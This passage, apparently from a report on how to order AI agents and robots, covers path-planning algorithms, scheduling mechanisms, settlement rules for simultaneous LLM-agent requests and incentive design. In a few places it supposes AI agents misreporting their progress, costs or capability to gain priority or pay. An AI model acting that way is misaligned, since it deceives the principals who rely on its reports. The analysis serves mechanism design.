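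2. Treat that path as a moving obstacle. It blocks each cell while the robot is there, and blocks the robot's destination from its arrival onwards.
3. Plan the quickest path for the next robot that avoids this obstacle, and add the new path to the obstacles.
4. Continue down the ranking. If a robot has no path left, the method fails.

In a serial dictatorship over paths, robots choose their paths in order of rank, and lower-ranked robots must keep out of the way of higher-ranked ones. A robot that cares only about its own arrival time therefore has no reason to misstate its destination.

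The order can determine whether the method finds a solution. *Searching with Consistent Prioritization for Multi-Agent Path Finding* (Ma, Harabor and colleagues, 2018) gives an example with a five-cell corridor and a siding next to cell 3. Robot 1 must go from cell 1 to cell 5, and robot 2 from cell 3 to cell 2. If robot 1 plans first, it drives straight through while robot 2 waits in the siding. If robot 2 plans first, it moves to cell 2 and stays there, so robot 1 can never get past.

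Sometimes no fixed order works. Keep the same corridor, but let the robots start at opposite ends and swap places. Whichever robot plans first drives straight through and reaches cell 3 at step 2. The other needs two steps to reach cell 3 and a third to enter the siding, so it can't get out of the way in time. Yet a solution exists:

| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
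| Robot 1's cell | 1 | 2 | 3 | Siding | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Robot 2's cell | 5 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

Both robots lose time in this solution, robot 1 in the siding and robot 2 while waiting for robot 1 to get there. Prioritised planning can't find this solution because a higher-ranked robot never gives way to a lower-ranked one.

Ma and colleagues prove that every priority order works in layouts where each robot can wait indefinitely at its start and at its destination without blocking the others, because in the worst case the robots can travel one at a time. A principal can give coding agents a similar guarantee by ensuring that each can wait without holding a file that another needs.

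### Searching for an order

Ten robots can be ranked in 3,628,800 orders, which is usually too many to try them all. *Priority-Based Search*, the more scalable of two methods by Ma and colleagues, ranks two robots only when their paths collide. It first plans every path separately. When it finds a collision, it gives one robot priority and replans the other's path, along with any lower-ranked paths that collide with the new one. If that ranking doesn't lead to a collision-free plan, it goes back and tries the opposite ranking.

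On small-grid test problems that all the compared methods could solve, its total travel time was never more than 4% above the best possible. When robots left the map on arrival, it planned for 600 of them in about 35 seconds. Among the fixed orders tested, ranking robots with short journeys first gave the quickest solutions but failed most often, because those robots arrived early, parked and blocked the rest.

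A search over orders can't solve the swap in the corridor, because neither order works. Even the right order can fail if a robot has two equally short paths and takes the one that blocks a lower-ranked robot. *An Analysis of Constraint-Based Multi-Agent Pathfinding Algorithms* (2025) classifies a close relative of Priority-Based Search as incomplete, meaning it may miss solutions that exist.

### Priorities that change and pass between robots

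Another approach lets ranks change as the robots move. Okumura, Machida and colleagues (2019), in *Priority Inheritance with Backtracking for Iterative Multi-agent Path Finding*, present an algorithm known as PIBT, which plans one step at a time:

1. Raise the priority of every robot that has not reached its destination, and reset the priority of every robot that has.
2. Starting with the highest priority, let each robot reserve the neighbouring cell closest to its destination.
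3. If a lower-priority robot occupies that cell, it *inherits* the higher priority and must find somewhere to go before the others choose. It may push another robot in the same way.
4. If the pushed robot has nowhere to go, it reports failure, and the robot that pushed it tries its next-best cell. This is the backtracking.

Without inheritance, a middle-ranked robot could hold up the top-ranked robot by trapping a low-ranked one in the top robot's path. *Time-Independent Planning for Multiple Moving Agents* (2020) traces the idea of inheritance to 1990 work on resource scheduling, where a low-priority program can hold a resource that a high-priority one needs.

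Okumura and colleagues prove that every robot eventually reaches its destination if every two neighbouring cells lie on a loop. The top-priority robot can always advance, because the robots it pushes can shift around the loop until one of them reaches a free cell or the cell that the top-priority robot has just left. Once that robot arrives, its priority drops below that of every robot still travelling, and another robot gets top priority. The robots may not all be at their destinations at the same time, but this matters little in a warehouse where each soon gets a new job.

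The guarantee doesn't hold without loops. In the corridor, if robot 1 has the higher priority, it pushes robot 2 back to cell 5 and can't move it any further, so both stay where they are forever. Another drawback, which *Anytime Single-Step MAPF Planning with Anytime PIBT* (2025) points out, is that the top robot takes its best move even if that delays all the others.

Rising priorities could also give AI agents from different firms an incentive to misreport their own progress, since an agent could keep gaining rank by never reporting that it had finished. This problem doesn't arise when one planner controls every robot.

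PIBT is still widely used, mostly inside larger searches. LaCAM*, a descendant of PIBT, uses it to propose the next joint move. If that move leads back to an arrangement the search has already tried, LaCAM* forces particular robots into particular cells and tries again. *A Lightweight Traffic Map for Efficient Anytime LaCAM* (2026) explains that this eventually covers every reachable arrangement, so the search finds a solution if one exists and time allows. The search can take very long in crowded corridors.

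Chang and Harabor (2026), in *Goal-Branching LaCAM*, address such jams by giving the blocking robots temporary destinations, such as a siding, until the others have passed. On mazes and rooms with robots in 60–90% of the free cells, their method solved 89% of problems, compared with 44% for LaCAM*. On problems both solved, its solutions were 15–22% worse. *Scalable Iterative Multi-Agent Path Finding under Turn Constraints* (2026) notes that PIBT assumes a robot can leave its cell at once, but a physical robot may have to turn first. An AI agent that must save its work before releasing a file would break the same assumption.

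### Published orders in scheduling

An order can influence agents before any conflict occurs. Suppose each agent has a job to run, chooses a machine to run it on, and wants it finished as early as possible. A *coordination mechanism* is a published rule for the order in which each machine runs the jobs it receives. Agents still choose their own machines, but the rule affects which ones they prefer.

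For example, two identical machines have to run three jobs, which take 1, 1 and 2 minutes. If each machine runs its shortest job first, the two short jobs go to different machines, because otherwise one would have to wait for the other. The long job starts after one of them and finishes at 3 minutes. If each machine runs its longest job first, the long job starts immediately and finishes at 2 minutes. Both short jobs go to the other machine, where they don't have to wait for it, so all three jobs finish within 2 minutes, which is the best possible.

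Running short jobs first does limited harm on identical machines with fixed job lengths, but it can do more harm than in this example. *Coordination Mechanisms with Time-Dependent Processing Times* (2026) describes a case with four machines, many short jobs and one long job, where each job takes slightly less time the later it starts. With the long job last on the list, the worst equilibrium takes more than 1.99 times as long as the best schedule.

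Much larger losses are possible if the machines differ in how well they suit each job. *Non-clairvoyant Scheduling Games* (2011) reports that, with m such machines, the price of anarchy is at least m/2 if each machine orders jobs using only their running times on that machine and never interrupts a job, subject to one further assumption. With 100 machines, the last job could finish 50 times later than necessary. A rule that also considers how long each job would take elsewhere reduces the price of anarchy to the order of log m. Under this rule, each machine first runs the jobs it handles almost as well as any other machine would, which gives agents a reason to send their jobs to the machines that suit them.

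Some published orders leave the agents with no equilibrium, so however they are arranged, at least one wants to switch machines. *Inner Product Spaces for MinSum Coordination Mechanisms* (2010) notes that this can happen under Smith's rule, which runs jobs in order of their importance per minute of running time. *Coordination Mechanisms with Rank-Based Utilities* (2025) proves that, for agents that care how they rank against their rivals, the operator can prevent this on two identical machines by giving one machine the reverse of the other's list.

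### Settling simultaneous requests from AI agents

Programs that run several language-model agents in a shared simulated world face the same conflicts. The agents all see the same state and each requests an action, but two may request the same place. *Auditing Action Settlement in LLM Agent Environments* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, October 2026) compared five rules for settling such requests. In one set of tests, six agents went through a doorway, and in another they moved in single file. The table shows the results with six agents.

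| Rule | Who gets a contested place | Agents at their goal, doorway | Average steps to goal, single file | Agents blocked 8 or more times in a row, doorway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint rejection | Nobody | 31% | 3.2 | 69% |
| Sequential | The agent whose request comes first | 90% | 5.2 | 4% |
| Fixed ID | The agent with the higher permanent rank | 92% | 3.2 | 8% |
| Random tickets | The agent with the better random draw | 90% | 3.2 | 7% |
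| Rotating slots | The agent whose turn it is to rank higher | 89% | 3.2 | 8% |

To measure the effect of response order, Chen and colleagues ran eight six-agent situations under each rule, with the requests in all 720 possible orders. The agents' final positions depended on the order only under the sequential rule, which produced four different outcomes when agents competed for a place and six when they moved in single file. Single-file movement was also slower under this rule, because an agent whose request comes too early finds the cell ahead still occupied, while the other rules move the whole line together. The sequential rule also gives agents a reason to race to submit their requests.

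The other four rules removed the effect of response order, at least on the agents' positions, but they aren't equally useful. Joint rejection treats all agents alike, but agents that keep requesting the same place keep blocking one another. In a test where four agents had to visit a shared hub and return, none finished under joint rejection, while all four finished under every other rule.

The three ranking rules did about equally well, but none was optimal. Across 120 random situations, the agents could have made 495 moves in total, and each rule allowed 487 or 488. Sometimes a place went to an agent that turned out to be unable to move, and the place was not passed to the runner-up.

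These results come from scripted agents that followed shortest paths, so they test the rules, not how language models behave. Chen and colleagues also examined 30 earlier runs with real language models. The usable records contained 5,379 requests but no valid competition for a place, so all five rules gave identical positions. A live trial with such competition stopped after six steps because of a server error. The tasks were small and spatial, and the study doesn't establish which rule is fair in the long run or whether language models would change their requests once they learned how the program settles conflicts.

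## How differences in capability change the order

When two agents are identical, it makes no difference to the principal which goes first or ranks higher. When they differ, the right place for the more capable one depends on what it is better at. Effort may be a small burden to it, its work may have a large effect on success, it may foresee what others will do, or it may bargain well, and these four strengths favour different orders.

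### Low cost in the joint project

Suppose work costs one agent 1 and the other 2, perhaps because the second runs on a model that uses twice as many tokens to write the same tests. If the agents work in sequence, the one that goes first needs a bonus of 4/3 times its cost, and the one that goes last needs twice its cost. With ranked bonuses, the top-ranked agent needs four times its cost, and the second-ranked agent needs twice its cost.

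| Scheme | Bonus of the low-cost agent | Bonus of the high-cost agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sequence, low-cost agent last | 2 | 8/3 | 14/3 |
| Sequence, low-cost agent first | 4/3 | 4 | 16/3 |
| Ranked, low-cost agent on top | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Ranked, low-cost agent second | 2 | 8 | 10 |

The principal saves money by giving the low-cost agent the position with the larger multiple, which is the last in a sequence and the top in a ranking.

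When agents act in sequence, the risk of losing the later agent's effort motivates the earlier agent at no expense to the principal, so the agent that is more expensive to motivate should go first. When agents are ranked, the principal must instead pay the top agent enough to work even if its partner shirks, so the top agent should be the one that is cheaper to motivate.

Winter proves that, for sequences of any length, the cheapest scheme that gets everyone to work puts agents in descending order of cost. The total bonus is the sum of each agent's cost times the multiple for its position, and this sum is smallest when the largest costs are paired with the smallest multiples. For example, if five agents have costs from 1 to 5 and tasks that succeed half the time when neglected, the bonuses in sequence total 17.5 in the best order and 21.9 in the reverse order. With ranked bonuses, they total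 114 with the lowest-cost agent on top and 258 with the highest-cost agent on top, so a mistake about who has the lower cost raises the total far more in a ranking.

As with equal agents, the order makes no difference to the bill if efforts are substitutes.

Leaving out the high-cost agent would not help in the joint project. The low-cost agent working alone needs a bonus of 4, which it collects half the time. Hiring it alone is better than hiring nobody only if success is worth more than 8, and in that case the principal does even better by paying both agents. Both agents would rather go last. The low-cost agent nets 1 going last and 1/3 going first, and the high-cost agent nets 2 and 2/3, so each has a stake in what it reports about its own cost.

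### Low cost in the shared resource

Now suppose one of the agents sharing the resource is weaker, and its yield is reduced by 3 for every unit it uses. The joint yield is highest, at 36, when the abler agent uses 6 units and the weaker agent uses none. In the table, absolute priority means that the lower-ranked agent may do nothing that harms the higher-ranked one, and the joint yield includes the weaker agent's reduction.

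| Rule | Units used by the abler agent | Units used by the weaker agent | Joint yield |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel | 5 | 2 | 29 |
| Sequence, abler agent first | 7.5 | 0.75 | 28.7 |
| Sequence, weaker agent first | 4.5 | 3 | 24.75 |
| Absolute priority for the abler agent | 6 | 0 | 36 |
| Absolute priority for the weaker agent | 0 | 4.5 | 20.25 |

When agents share a resource, the low-cost agent should go first in a sequence, whereas in the joint project it should go last. Going first lets an agent take more of the resource and crowd out the other, so the principal wants the first agent to be the one that makes better use of each unit.

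Choosing the right first agent matters more when the rule gives that agent more power. Putting the wrong agent first makes the result worse by about 4 in a sequence and by almost 16 under absolute priority. Absolute priority produces both the best and the worst results in the table. Parallel authorisation is safer because the principal doesn't have to choose which agent goes first.

A wide enough capability gap also reverses the earlier finding that agents waste more of the resource when they act in sequence than in parallel. Once the weaker agent's extra cost passes about 3.2 per unit, putting the more capable agent first gives a higher joint yield than parallel use. At an extra cost of 4, the more capable agent takes 8 units and the weaker agent takes none, for a joint yield of 32, compared with 30.2 in parallel.

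Treating the agents equally works badly here. A cap of 3 units each, which was efficient for identical agents, now yields 27, less than with no cap, because it reserves half the resource for the agent that makes worse use of it. The best uniform price, about 2.6 per unit, raises the yield to 32, still short of 36. A higher price would reduce the weaker agent's use further, but it would also make the more capable agent use too little.

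The principal can fix this by charging each agent for the harm it would do at the efficient point. The weaker agent would pay 6 per unit, because each unit it used would lower the yield on the abler agent's 6 units. The abler agent would pay nothing, because it would have nobody to harm. The weaker agent then uses nothing, and the abler agent uses 6 units.

Tradable quotas reach the same total and leave the weaker agent better off. If each agent starts with a quota of 3 units, a unit is worth 6 to the more capable agent and 3 to the weaker one. The more capable agent can buy all 3 of the weaker agent's units at 4.5 each. It then nets 22.5 and the weaker agent nets 13.5, compared with 18 and 9 without the trade.

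### Large effect on success

One agent's work may also matter more than its partner's. For example, one agent might build a project's login module while another builds its report page. The login module still works a quarter of the time if its agent shirks, and the report page still works three-quarters of the time if its agent shirks. Working reduces each agent's payoff by 1, and the principal sees only whether the whole project succeeds.

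When the agents act in sequence, if the first agent shirks, the second does too, which cuts the chance of success to 3/16. This holds in either order, so the first agent's bonus is always 16/13, or about 1.23. If the login agent goes last, it needs a bonus of 4/3, because shirking would reduce its chance of a bonus by three-quarters. If the report agent goes last, it needs 4, because shirking would reduce its chance by only a quarter. The total is 2.56 with the login agent last and 5.23 with the report agent last.

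Winter also proves in general that the important tasks should go late in the sequence, to agents whose effort few others can observe. An agent with an important task hurts its own prospects so much by shirking that it needs little further discipline from the agents after it.

Ranked bonuses again reverse the order. The bonuses total 5.78 with the login agent on top and 17.33 with the report agent on top. The second total is higher because the report agent must then be willing to work even if the login module is neglected, when its effort raises the chance of success only from 3/16 to 1/4, so it needs a bonus of 16.

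### Tasks the principal can check one by one

The order matters to the principal for other reasons if it can verify each task's result and pay for each task separately. It can then stop after a failure, so the order determines how much it spends before learning that the project has failed.

Agastya and Birulin (2021), in *Optimal Scheduling under Adverse Selection & Hidden Actions*, find a simple rule for this case. In their model, task i costs its agent cᵢ and succeeds with probability qᵢ if the agent makes an effort, but never otherwise. Success adds rᵢ to the project's value, and there is a further reward if every task succeeds. The principal should start at once on any task that pays for itself, meaning one with qᵢrᵢ of at least cᵢ. It should take the others one at a time, stopping at the first failure, in descending order of

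(qᵢrᵢ − cᵢ) / (1 − qᵢ).

This is because swapping two neighbouring tasks changes the expected loss but not the chance that both succeed. Suppose two tasks cost 1 each and are worth nothing separately, and the risky one succeeds half the time while the safe one succeeds nine times in ten. If the risky task goes first, the principal expects to spend 1 + 0.5 = 1.5, because it pays for the safe task only if the risky one succeeds. If the safe task goes first, the principal expects to spend 1 + 0.9 = 1.9, because it usually pays for the risky task as well.

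The same formula can order agents instead of tasks. If the stages of a job are fixed and any agent can do any stage, the more reliable agents should come later, because a failure near the end wastes everything the principal has already paid for. Michael Kremer had already found this pattern in a model of an economy where each stage's output is the next stage's input.

The rule holds only if work stops after a failure. If the principal can run an agent again until its task succeeds, as it often can with software, the two tasks above take an average of 2 and 1.11 runs in either order, so reliability gives no reason to prefer either order.

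*Task ordering in incentives under externalities* (Agastya, Bag and Pepito, 2016) examines how to order two tasks with observable results, and how the order changes when one task affects the other. It defines a task as more essential if its failure reduces the project's chance of success by a greater percentage, measured from a cutoff specific to the task. If the tasks are independent, the more essential one should go first. A riskier task can be either more or less essential, so this rule does not always put the riskier task first.

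Externalities can overturn that order, so a task with a much higher impact may belong first even if it is less essential. In the example above, suppose the safe task produces tests that raise the risky task's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.8. With the safe task first, the principal expects to spend 1.9 for a 72% chance of finishing the project, compared with 1.5 for a 45% chance with the risky task first. If the project is worth doing, the safe task should now go first.

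If success in one task makes the other harder, for example by using up memory that the other needs, the task that does less harm should go first. *Sequential tasks and moral hazard* (2022) derives this rule for two-stage projects, and also shows that the higher-impact task should go first when the tasks help each other.

These results put essential tasks early, while Winter puts important ones late. The two are compatible because they differ in what the principal can observe. In Winter's model, the principal can pay only for the success of the whole project, so it uses the order to make agents discipline one another. When the principal can verify and pay for each task, it doesn't need that discipline and can use the order to avoid wasted spending. A team of coding agents with a separate automated test for each piece is closer to the second case.

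### Strength in bargaining

An agent, or more often the firm that runs it, can also have strong bargaining power. This is separate from how well the agent does the work, but it affects both what the agents produce and which order the principal prefers.

*Bargaining Power and the Optimal Sequence of Negotiations* (Münster and Reisinger, 2026) studies a principal that negotiates in turn with two agents that differ only in bargaining strength. Each negotiation settles an action and a payment. One side makes a single offer, which the other accepts or rejects, and an agent's bargaining strength is the probability that it makes the offer. The second agent sees the first deal, nobody can renegotiate, and an agent that makes no deal is unaffected by the other agent's deal.

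Negotiating with the stronger agent first always produces at least as much total surplus as the reverse order, whether the agents help or harm each other. The principal and the first agent consider the second agent's gains only to the extent that the principal expects to capture them later. The principal captures more from a weaker agent, so the first deal is closer to efficient when the weaker agent goes second.

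In a numerical version of one of their examples, two firms can contribute to a shared tool. An ordinary contribution counts as 1 unit and costs nothing, while a thorough one counts as 2 units and costs 10. A tool made of 1, 2, 3 or 4 units is worth 1, 4, 12 or 13, respectively, to each firm that takes part. The stronger firm makes the offer 90% of the time and the weaker firm 20% of the time. In either order, the second firm makes an ordinary contribution.

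If the stronger firm goes first, a thorough contribution from it raises each firm's gain from 4 to 12. The principal expects to capture 80% of the weaker firm's extra 8, so the principal and the stronger firm together expect an extra benefit of 8 + 6.4 = 14.4, which exceeds the cost of 10. If the weaker firm goes first, the principal expects to capture only 10% of the stronger firm's extra gain. The principal and the weaker firm then expect an extra benefit of only 8 + 0.8 = 8.8, which is less than the cost, so they settle for an ordinary contribution. The total surplus is 14 with the stronger firm first and 8 with the weaker firm first.

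The principal nevertheless prefers the worse order, which gives it an average of 3.54 instead of 1.88. When the stronger firm makes the offer, it leaves the principal only what the principal would get if their talks broke down. If the principal negotiates with the stronger firm first, a breakdown would leave it to deal with the weaker firm alone. If it negotiates with the stronger firm second, it has usually already collected a payment from the weaker firm, and that payment includes the benefit the weaker firm expects from the stronger firm's participation. Münster and Reisinger prove that the loss from choosing the wrong order can approach the entire possible surplus.

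This second effect is easiest to see when each agent can only join or stay out, because the surplus is then the same in every order. The table shows the principal's average income when the stronger agent makes the offer three-quarters of the time and the weaker agent makes it a quarter of the time.

| Order of negotiations | Joining is worth 4 alone, 6 each together | Joining is worth 6 alone, 4 each together |
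|---|---|---|
| Stronger agent first | 4.875 | 5.125 |
| Weaker agent first | 5.875 | 4.125 |
| Both at once | 6 | 4 |

When externalities are positive, the principal prefers to negotiate with the weaker agent first, or with both at once. When they are negative, it prefers to start with the stronger agent, which is also the efficient order. Simultaneous negotiations work well when agents help each other because an agent that can't see the other negotiation assumes it succeeded and pays accordingly, even if that negotiation failed.

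When externalities are positive but small, the principal chooses the inefficient order, provided the two actions don't interact in its own payoff. When they are moderate, either order can be best for the principal. The result also assumes that a deal's terms can't vary with later deals. Münster and Reisinger consider such deals rare and hard to enforce, but software could probably enforce them more easily. The principal could then use Segal's publicly conditional offers instead of relying on the order.

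### Who should divide the team's reward

A principal sometimes gives one of two agents authority over the other's pay, for example by hiring one firm and letting it subcontract part of the work. In *Providing Incentives with Private Contracts*, Buffa, Liu and White (2022) ask when this is worthwhile and which agent should lead.

In their model, a project worth 1 succeeds with probability e₁^α₁ × e₂^α₂, where eᵢ is agent i's effort and αᵢ its skill. Effort costs each agent eᵢ²/2. Efforts are complements, so each agent works harder if it believes the other has a large bonus. When bonuses are private, the principal is again tempted to cut one agent's bonus without the other knowing, and both agents work less because they expect this.

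A leader removes part of the problem. The principal gives it a total budget, and the leader decides how much to offer its partner, so it knows exactly what incentive the partner has. The drawback is that the leader keeps too much for itself. Solving the model for two equally skilled agents gives these results, with the principal's profit scaled to 100 when it sets private bonuses itself:

| | Skill of 0.8 each | Skill of 0.4 each |
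|---|---|---|
| Principal's profit with public bonuses | 179 | 102 |
| Principal's profit with private bonuses | 100 | 100 |
| Principal's profit with a leader | 122 | 87 |
| Leader's share of the budget | 60% | 80% |

A leader is therefore useful when agents are skilled and harmful when they are less skilled. Highly skilled agents' efforts depend more on each other, so secrecy does more damage and the leader has more reason to pay its partner well. Buffa and colleagues find that the agents must also be similar enough in skill. If they differ, the more skilled one should lead, so that the excess pay goes to the agent whose effort responds more to it.

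With public bonuses, appointing a leader is never the best choice. A principal that runs all the agents can list every bonus in a file that they can all read but not change, so the argument for a leader applies mainly to agents run by outside firms. It also depends on the agents avoiding a bad equilibrium. In this model, one agent's effort is useless without the other's, so it is always an equilibrium for neither to work, and appointing a leader doesn't rule this out.

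### Foresight

In a sequence, only the last agent can do without foresight, which is a reason to put the agent with the most foresight first.

In the joint project with equal costs of 1, the first agent will work for a bonus of 4/3 if it has foresight, but needs 2 if it assumes its partner will work regardless. If only one of the two agents has foresight, the bonuses total 10/3 when that agent goes first and 4 when it goes last.

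Putting the agent with foresight first can conflict with the rule of putting the low-cost agent last. Suppose the agent with foresight has a cost of 1, and its partner has a cost of 2 and no foresight. If the partner had foresight, putting the low-cost agent last would require bonuses totaling 14/3. But without foresight, the partner would not anticipate the consequences of shirking and would need a bonus of 4 instead of 8/3, raising the total to 6. Putting the low-cost agent first requires only 16/3. The principal could also try to supply the missing foresight by telling the first agent how the second will respond.

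With ranked bonuses, by contrast, the agent with less foresight should rank first. The top agent needs no foresight because it will work whatever the second agent does, while the second agent must infer from the top agent's offer that the top agent will work.

In the shared resource, foresight in the first agent can even lower the joint yield. With the unequal agents above, if the abler agent goes first and ignores its partner, it takes 6 units, the weaker one then takes 1.5, and the joint yield is 29.25. With foresight, the abler agent takes 7.5 units to limit what its partner takes, and the yield falls to 28.7. Foresight benefits the agent that has it, but it benefits the principal only if the agent's interests align with the principal's.

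A principal should be cautious about assuming much foresight in language models. The coding agents in CooperBench sometimes ignored plans their partners had shared, and predicting an unstated plan should be harder than using a stated one. This evidence is indirect, because ignoring a message may reflect poor attention rather than poor prediction. A more direct test would have an agent move first in the joint project and vary only how its partner would respond.

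### Capability without alignment

So far, "more capable" has meant better at pursuing one's own payoff. Whether this helps an agent's principal depends on how closely the agent's payoff matches what the principal wants. *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) separates capability from this match using four measures, each running from 0 to 1. In its model, every agent acts for its own principal.

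| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to its principal's, on a common scale; 1 means identical and 0 means opposite |
| Individual capability | How close an agent comes to the best payoff available to it, given what the others do |
| Collective alignment | How similar each agent's preferences are to those of an imaginary agent that wants the highest total payoff, with more weight on agents that have more at stake |
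| Collective capability | How much of the gap between the worst equilibrium and the best total the agents manage to close by working together |

Each of the four measures can take any value, whatever the other three are, so an agent's skill is no evidence of its alignment.

Two bounds connect the measures to the principals' welfare. The first limits how far the principals' total welfare falls below the best they could achieve. This limit depends on how well each agent's preferences match its principal's and on how far the agents fall short of their own best total. The agents' shortfall depends on both kinds of capability. The bound also corrects for any difference between how the agents weigh one another's interests and how their principals' stakes compare. The second bound uses collective alignment to limit the gap between the principals' best achievable total and an ideal in which every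 principal gets its favourite outcome at once. That gap disappears if all the agents have the same principal.

Controlling each agent well is not enough on its own. Sourbut and colleagues give an example with two self-driving cars, each choosing between a motorway and a beach road. A car alone on its road gets 6 on the motorway or 2 on the beach road. If both cars choose the same road, each gets 3 on the motorway or 0 on the beach road. Each car prefers the motorway whatever the other does, so both take it and get 6 in total, when they would get 8 on separate roads. Taking turns to choose doesn't help, because the second car still prefers a shared motorway to an empty beach road. Absolute priority helps because it keeps the second car off the first car's road.

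The more capable agent does not always deserve priority. Suppose car 1's passenger in the example instead values the beach road at 6 and the motorway at 2, but the car still pursues speed. Car 2 and its passenger both prefer the motorway.

- If car 1 has priority, it takes the motorway and car 2 has to take the beach road. Each passenger gets 2, for a total of 4.
- If car 2 has priority, it takes the motorway and car 1 has to take the beach road. Each passenger gets 6, for a total of 12.
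- If car 1 has priority but is so incapable that it picks a road at random, the total is 4 half the time and 12 the other half, or 8 on average.

Car 1's skill makes the outcome worse when Car 1 has priority, because it reliably secures the road its passenger doesn't want. Its skill does no harm when it goes second, because the choice made by the car with priority leaves Car 1 only the road its passenger prefers.

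How much misalignment a principal should tolerate depends on how much more capable the agent is. In the shared-resource example with unequal agents, suppose the more capable agent has absolute priority and a badly designed score that adds s points for every unit it uses. It then uses 6 + s/2 units, and the joint yield is 36 − s²/4. An error of 2 points per unit lowers the yield by only 1. An error of 8 points leads the agent to use 10 units and lowers the yield to 20, slightly less than the 20.25 that the weaker agent would produce with priority and a correct score. The more capable agent should therefore have priority only if its misalignment is small.

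Sourbut and colleagues generated random games with about ten outcomes and raised one of four measures at a time. The principals' average welfare rose with each measure. Alignment mattered more than capability in these games, probably because coordination is easy when there are few outcomes. These averages don't show which agent should come first in a particular game, as the car example illustrates. In their theory, small errors by several agents can also compound and sharply reduce everyone's payoff, although many games are robust to this.

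Sourbut and colleagues found alignment easier to estimate than capability when they had only limited observations of play. Estimating capability requires comparing what an agent achieved with what it could have achieved, and the record may not include those alternatives. Watching agents only as a team also doesn't show how well each would do alone, so a principal that wants to order them by capability should test them both separately and together.

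## Choosing an order when capability is unknown or payment is impossible

The best place in the order for an abler agent depends on what it is better at, but the principal must first find out which agent is abler, and cannot do so just by asking. In the shared-resource example with unequal agents, a weaker agent that gets absolute priority by passing as the abler one earns 20.25 instead of nothing, while the joint yield falls from 36 to 20.25. Both agents will therefore claim to be the abler one, so the principal learns nothing from their claims.

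In the joint project, agents are tempted to understate their ability because each agent's bonus is a multiple of the cost it reports. An agent with a cost of 1 that goes last earns a bonus of 2 if it reports honestly. If its partner reports a cost of 2, the agent can report 1.9, still go last and earn 3.8.

### Paying for the harm one causes

If the principal can charge the agents, it can make honesty pay. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment, named after the three economists who developed it between 1961 and 1973, works as follows:

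1. Each agent reports what every possible outcome is worth to it.
2. The principal picks the outcome with the highest reported total.
3. Each agent pays the loss its presence causes the others, which is what they could have had without it minus what they get in the chosen outcome.

Suppose the two unequal agents bid for absolute priority over the shared resource. Priority is worth 36 to the abler agent and 20.25 to the weaker one. If both bid honestly, the abler agent wins, pays the 20.25 that the weaker agent would have earned if the abler one were absent, and keeps 15.75. The weaker agent could win by bidding 40, but it would then pay 36 for priority worth only 20.25 to it. The abler agent saves nothing by bidding less, because its price depends only on the other's bid.

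Honesty is a dominant strategy under this payment in general. An agent ends up with its own value plus the others' reported value, minus an amount that its report can't change. If the agent reports its own value truthfully, the principal picks the outcome that maximises this sum.

The money goes to the principal, which is a drawback if the agents are supposed to share a resource among themselves. *Achieving the first best in sequencing problems* (Mitra, 2002) shows that, in a broad class of queueing problems, payments that sum to zero can make honesty a dominant strategy and produce the best order only if the cost of waiting is linear.

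### When one agent's value depends on what another knows

The payment relies on each agent knowing what each outcome is worth to it. But in a queue, the value of second place depends on how long the first agent's job takes, and the first agent may be the only one who knows that.

Suppose two agents need the same server, and each loses 1 for every minute until its job is finished. Agent A's job takes 10 minutes and agent B's takes 20. The total loss is 40 if A goes first and 50 if B does. If B is honest, it goes second and loses 30. If B claims that its job takes 5 minutes, it goes first, finishes after 20 minutes and pays 5 for the delay it claims to cause A. B then loses 25 in total, and A waits 20 minutes instead of the 5 that B claimed.

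Hain and Mitra (2001), in *Simple Sequencing Problems with Interdependent Costs*, prove that no Vickrey-Clarke-Groves payment makes honesty a dominant strategy here. They find a modified payment under which honesty is best as long as the others are honest too. With two agents, the one that goes second receives what the wait would cost an agent whose job was as long as the first agent's. If waiting costs are concave, each further minute adds less cost than the one before. The agent with the shorter job would then lose more by waiting than it receives, so it prefers to go first, while the agent with the longer job would lose less than it receives and prefers to go second. This order also has the lowest total cost.

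The modified payment fails if waiting costs are convex, as they are when a deadline approaches and each further minute adds more cost than the last. An ordinary auction for places then produces the worst possible order. In *Auction-Based Queue Disciplines* (Kittsteiner and Moldovanu, 2003), agents with private run times bid for places, the highest bidder goes first, and everyone pays its own bid. Suppose the cost is the square of the finishing time, and two agents have jobs of 1 and 3 minutes. A delay of 2 minutes would cost the short job 3² − 1² = 8 and the long job 5² − 3² = 16, so the agent with the long job bids more and goes first. The total cost is then 25, compared with 17 if the short job went first.

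Drawing lots would bring the average cost down to 21. Kittsteiner and Moldovanu show that capping the bids improves on the plain auction when costs are convex, because agents with long jobs then tie at the cap and the principal orders them at random. Among rules for two agents that keep honesty optimal whatever the run times, they find that the best one uses only what the principal already knows about likely run times, and draws lots if the agents' expected run times are equal.

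These results assume that the principal can't charge a fee after it has seen the run times. A server can measure run times automatically, which removes much of the difficulty. If B had to pay for the 20 minutes it actually delayed A, lying would raise its loss from 30 to 40.

### An auction for agents that prefer different orders

Agents can also disagree with the principal about the order of the tasks. *Mechanism Design for Task Delegation to Agents with Private Ordering Preferences* (Dobakhshari, Varshney and Gupta, 2019) gives an example in which the principal wants four tasks done in the order 1, 2, 3, 4 and an agent prefers the order 2, 1, 4, 3. Each task is one place away from where the principal wants it, so the agent's misalignment, which only the agent knows, is 4.

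If the principal simply hired the agent that reported the lowest misalignment, every agent would report a low one. If it paid agents for the effort they claimed to have made in changing their order, an agent that already preferred the right order could claim a large misalignment and collect the money for doing nothing. The auction avoids both problems:

1. Each agent reports its misalignment.
2. The agent with the lowest report gets the tasks.
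3. That agent does the tasks in whatever order it chooses, and the principal observes the order.
4. The principal pays it the second-lowest report minus the misalignment of the order it actually used.

Suppose the two lowest misalignments are 4 and 6, and each unit of misalignment costs an agent 1 to remove. The agent with a misalignment of 4 wins. If it follows the principal's order exactly, it receives 6 and spends 4. An agent with a misalignment above 6 could win by lying, but its cost would exceed its payment.

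Dobakhshari and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy. They also prove that the result is the best possible for the principal and agents together if the cost is linear, as it is here. With other costs, the winner may choose a worse order. Even in the linear case, the winner earns 2 either way, because it receives 6 − 4 = 2 at no cost if it keeps its own order. The optimality result relies on this indifferent agent choosing what is best for everyone. If the principal wants its own order followed exactly, it can deduct slightly more than 1 for each remaining unit of misalignment. The winner then strictly prefers that order and still has no reason to lie.

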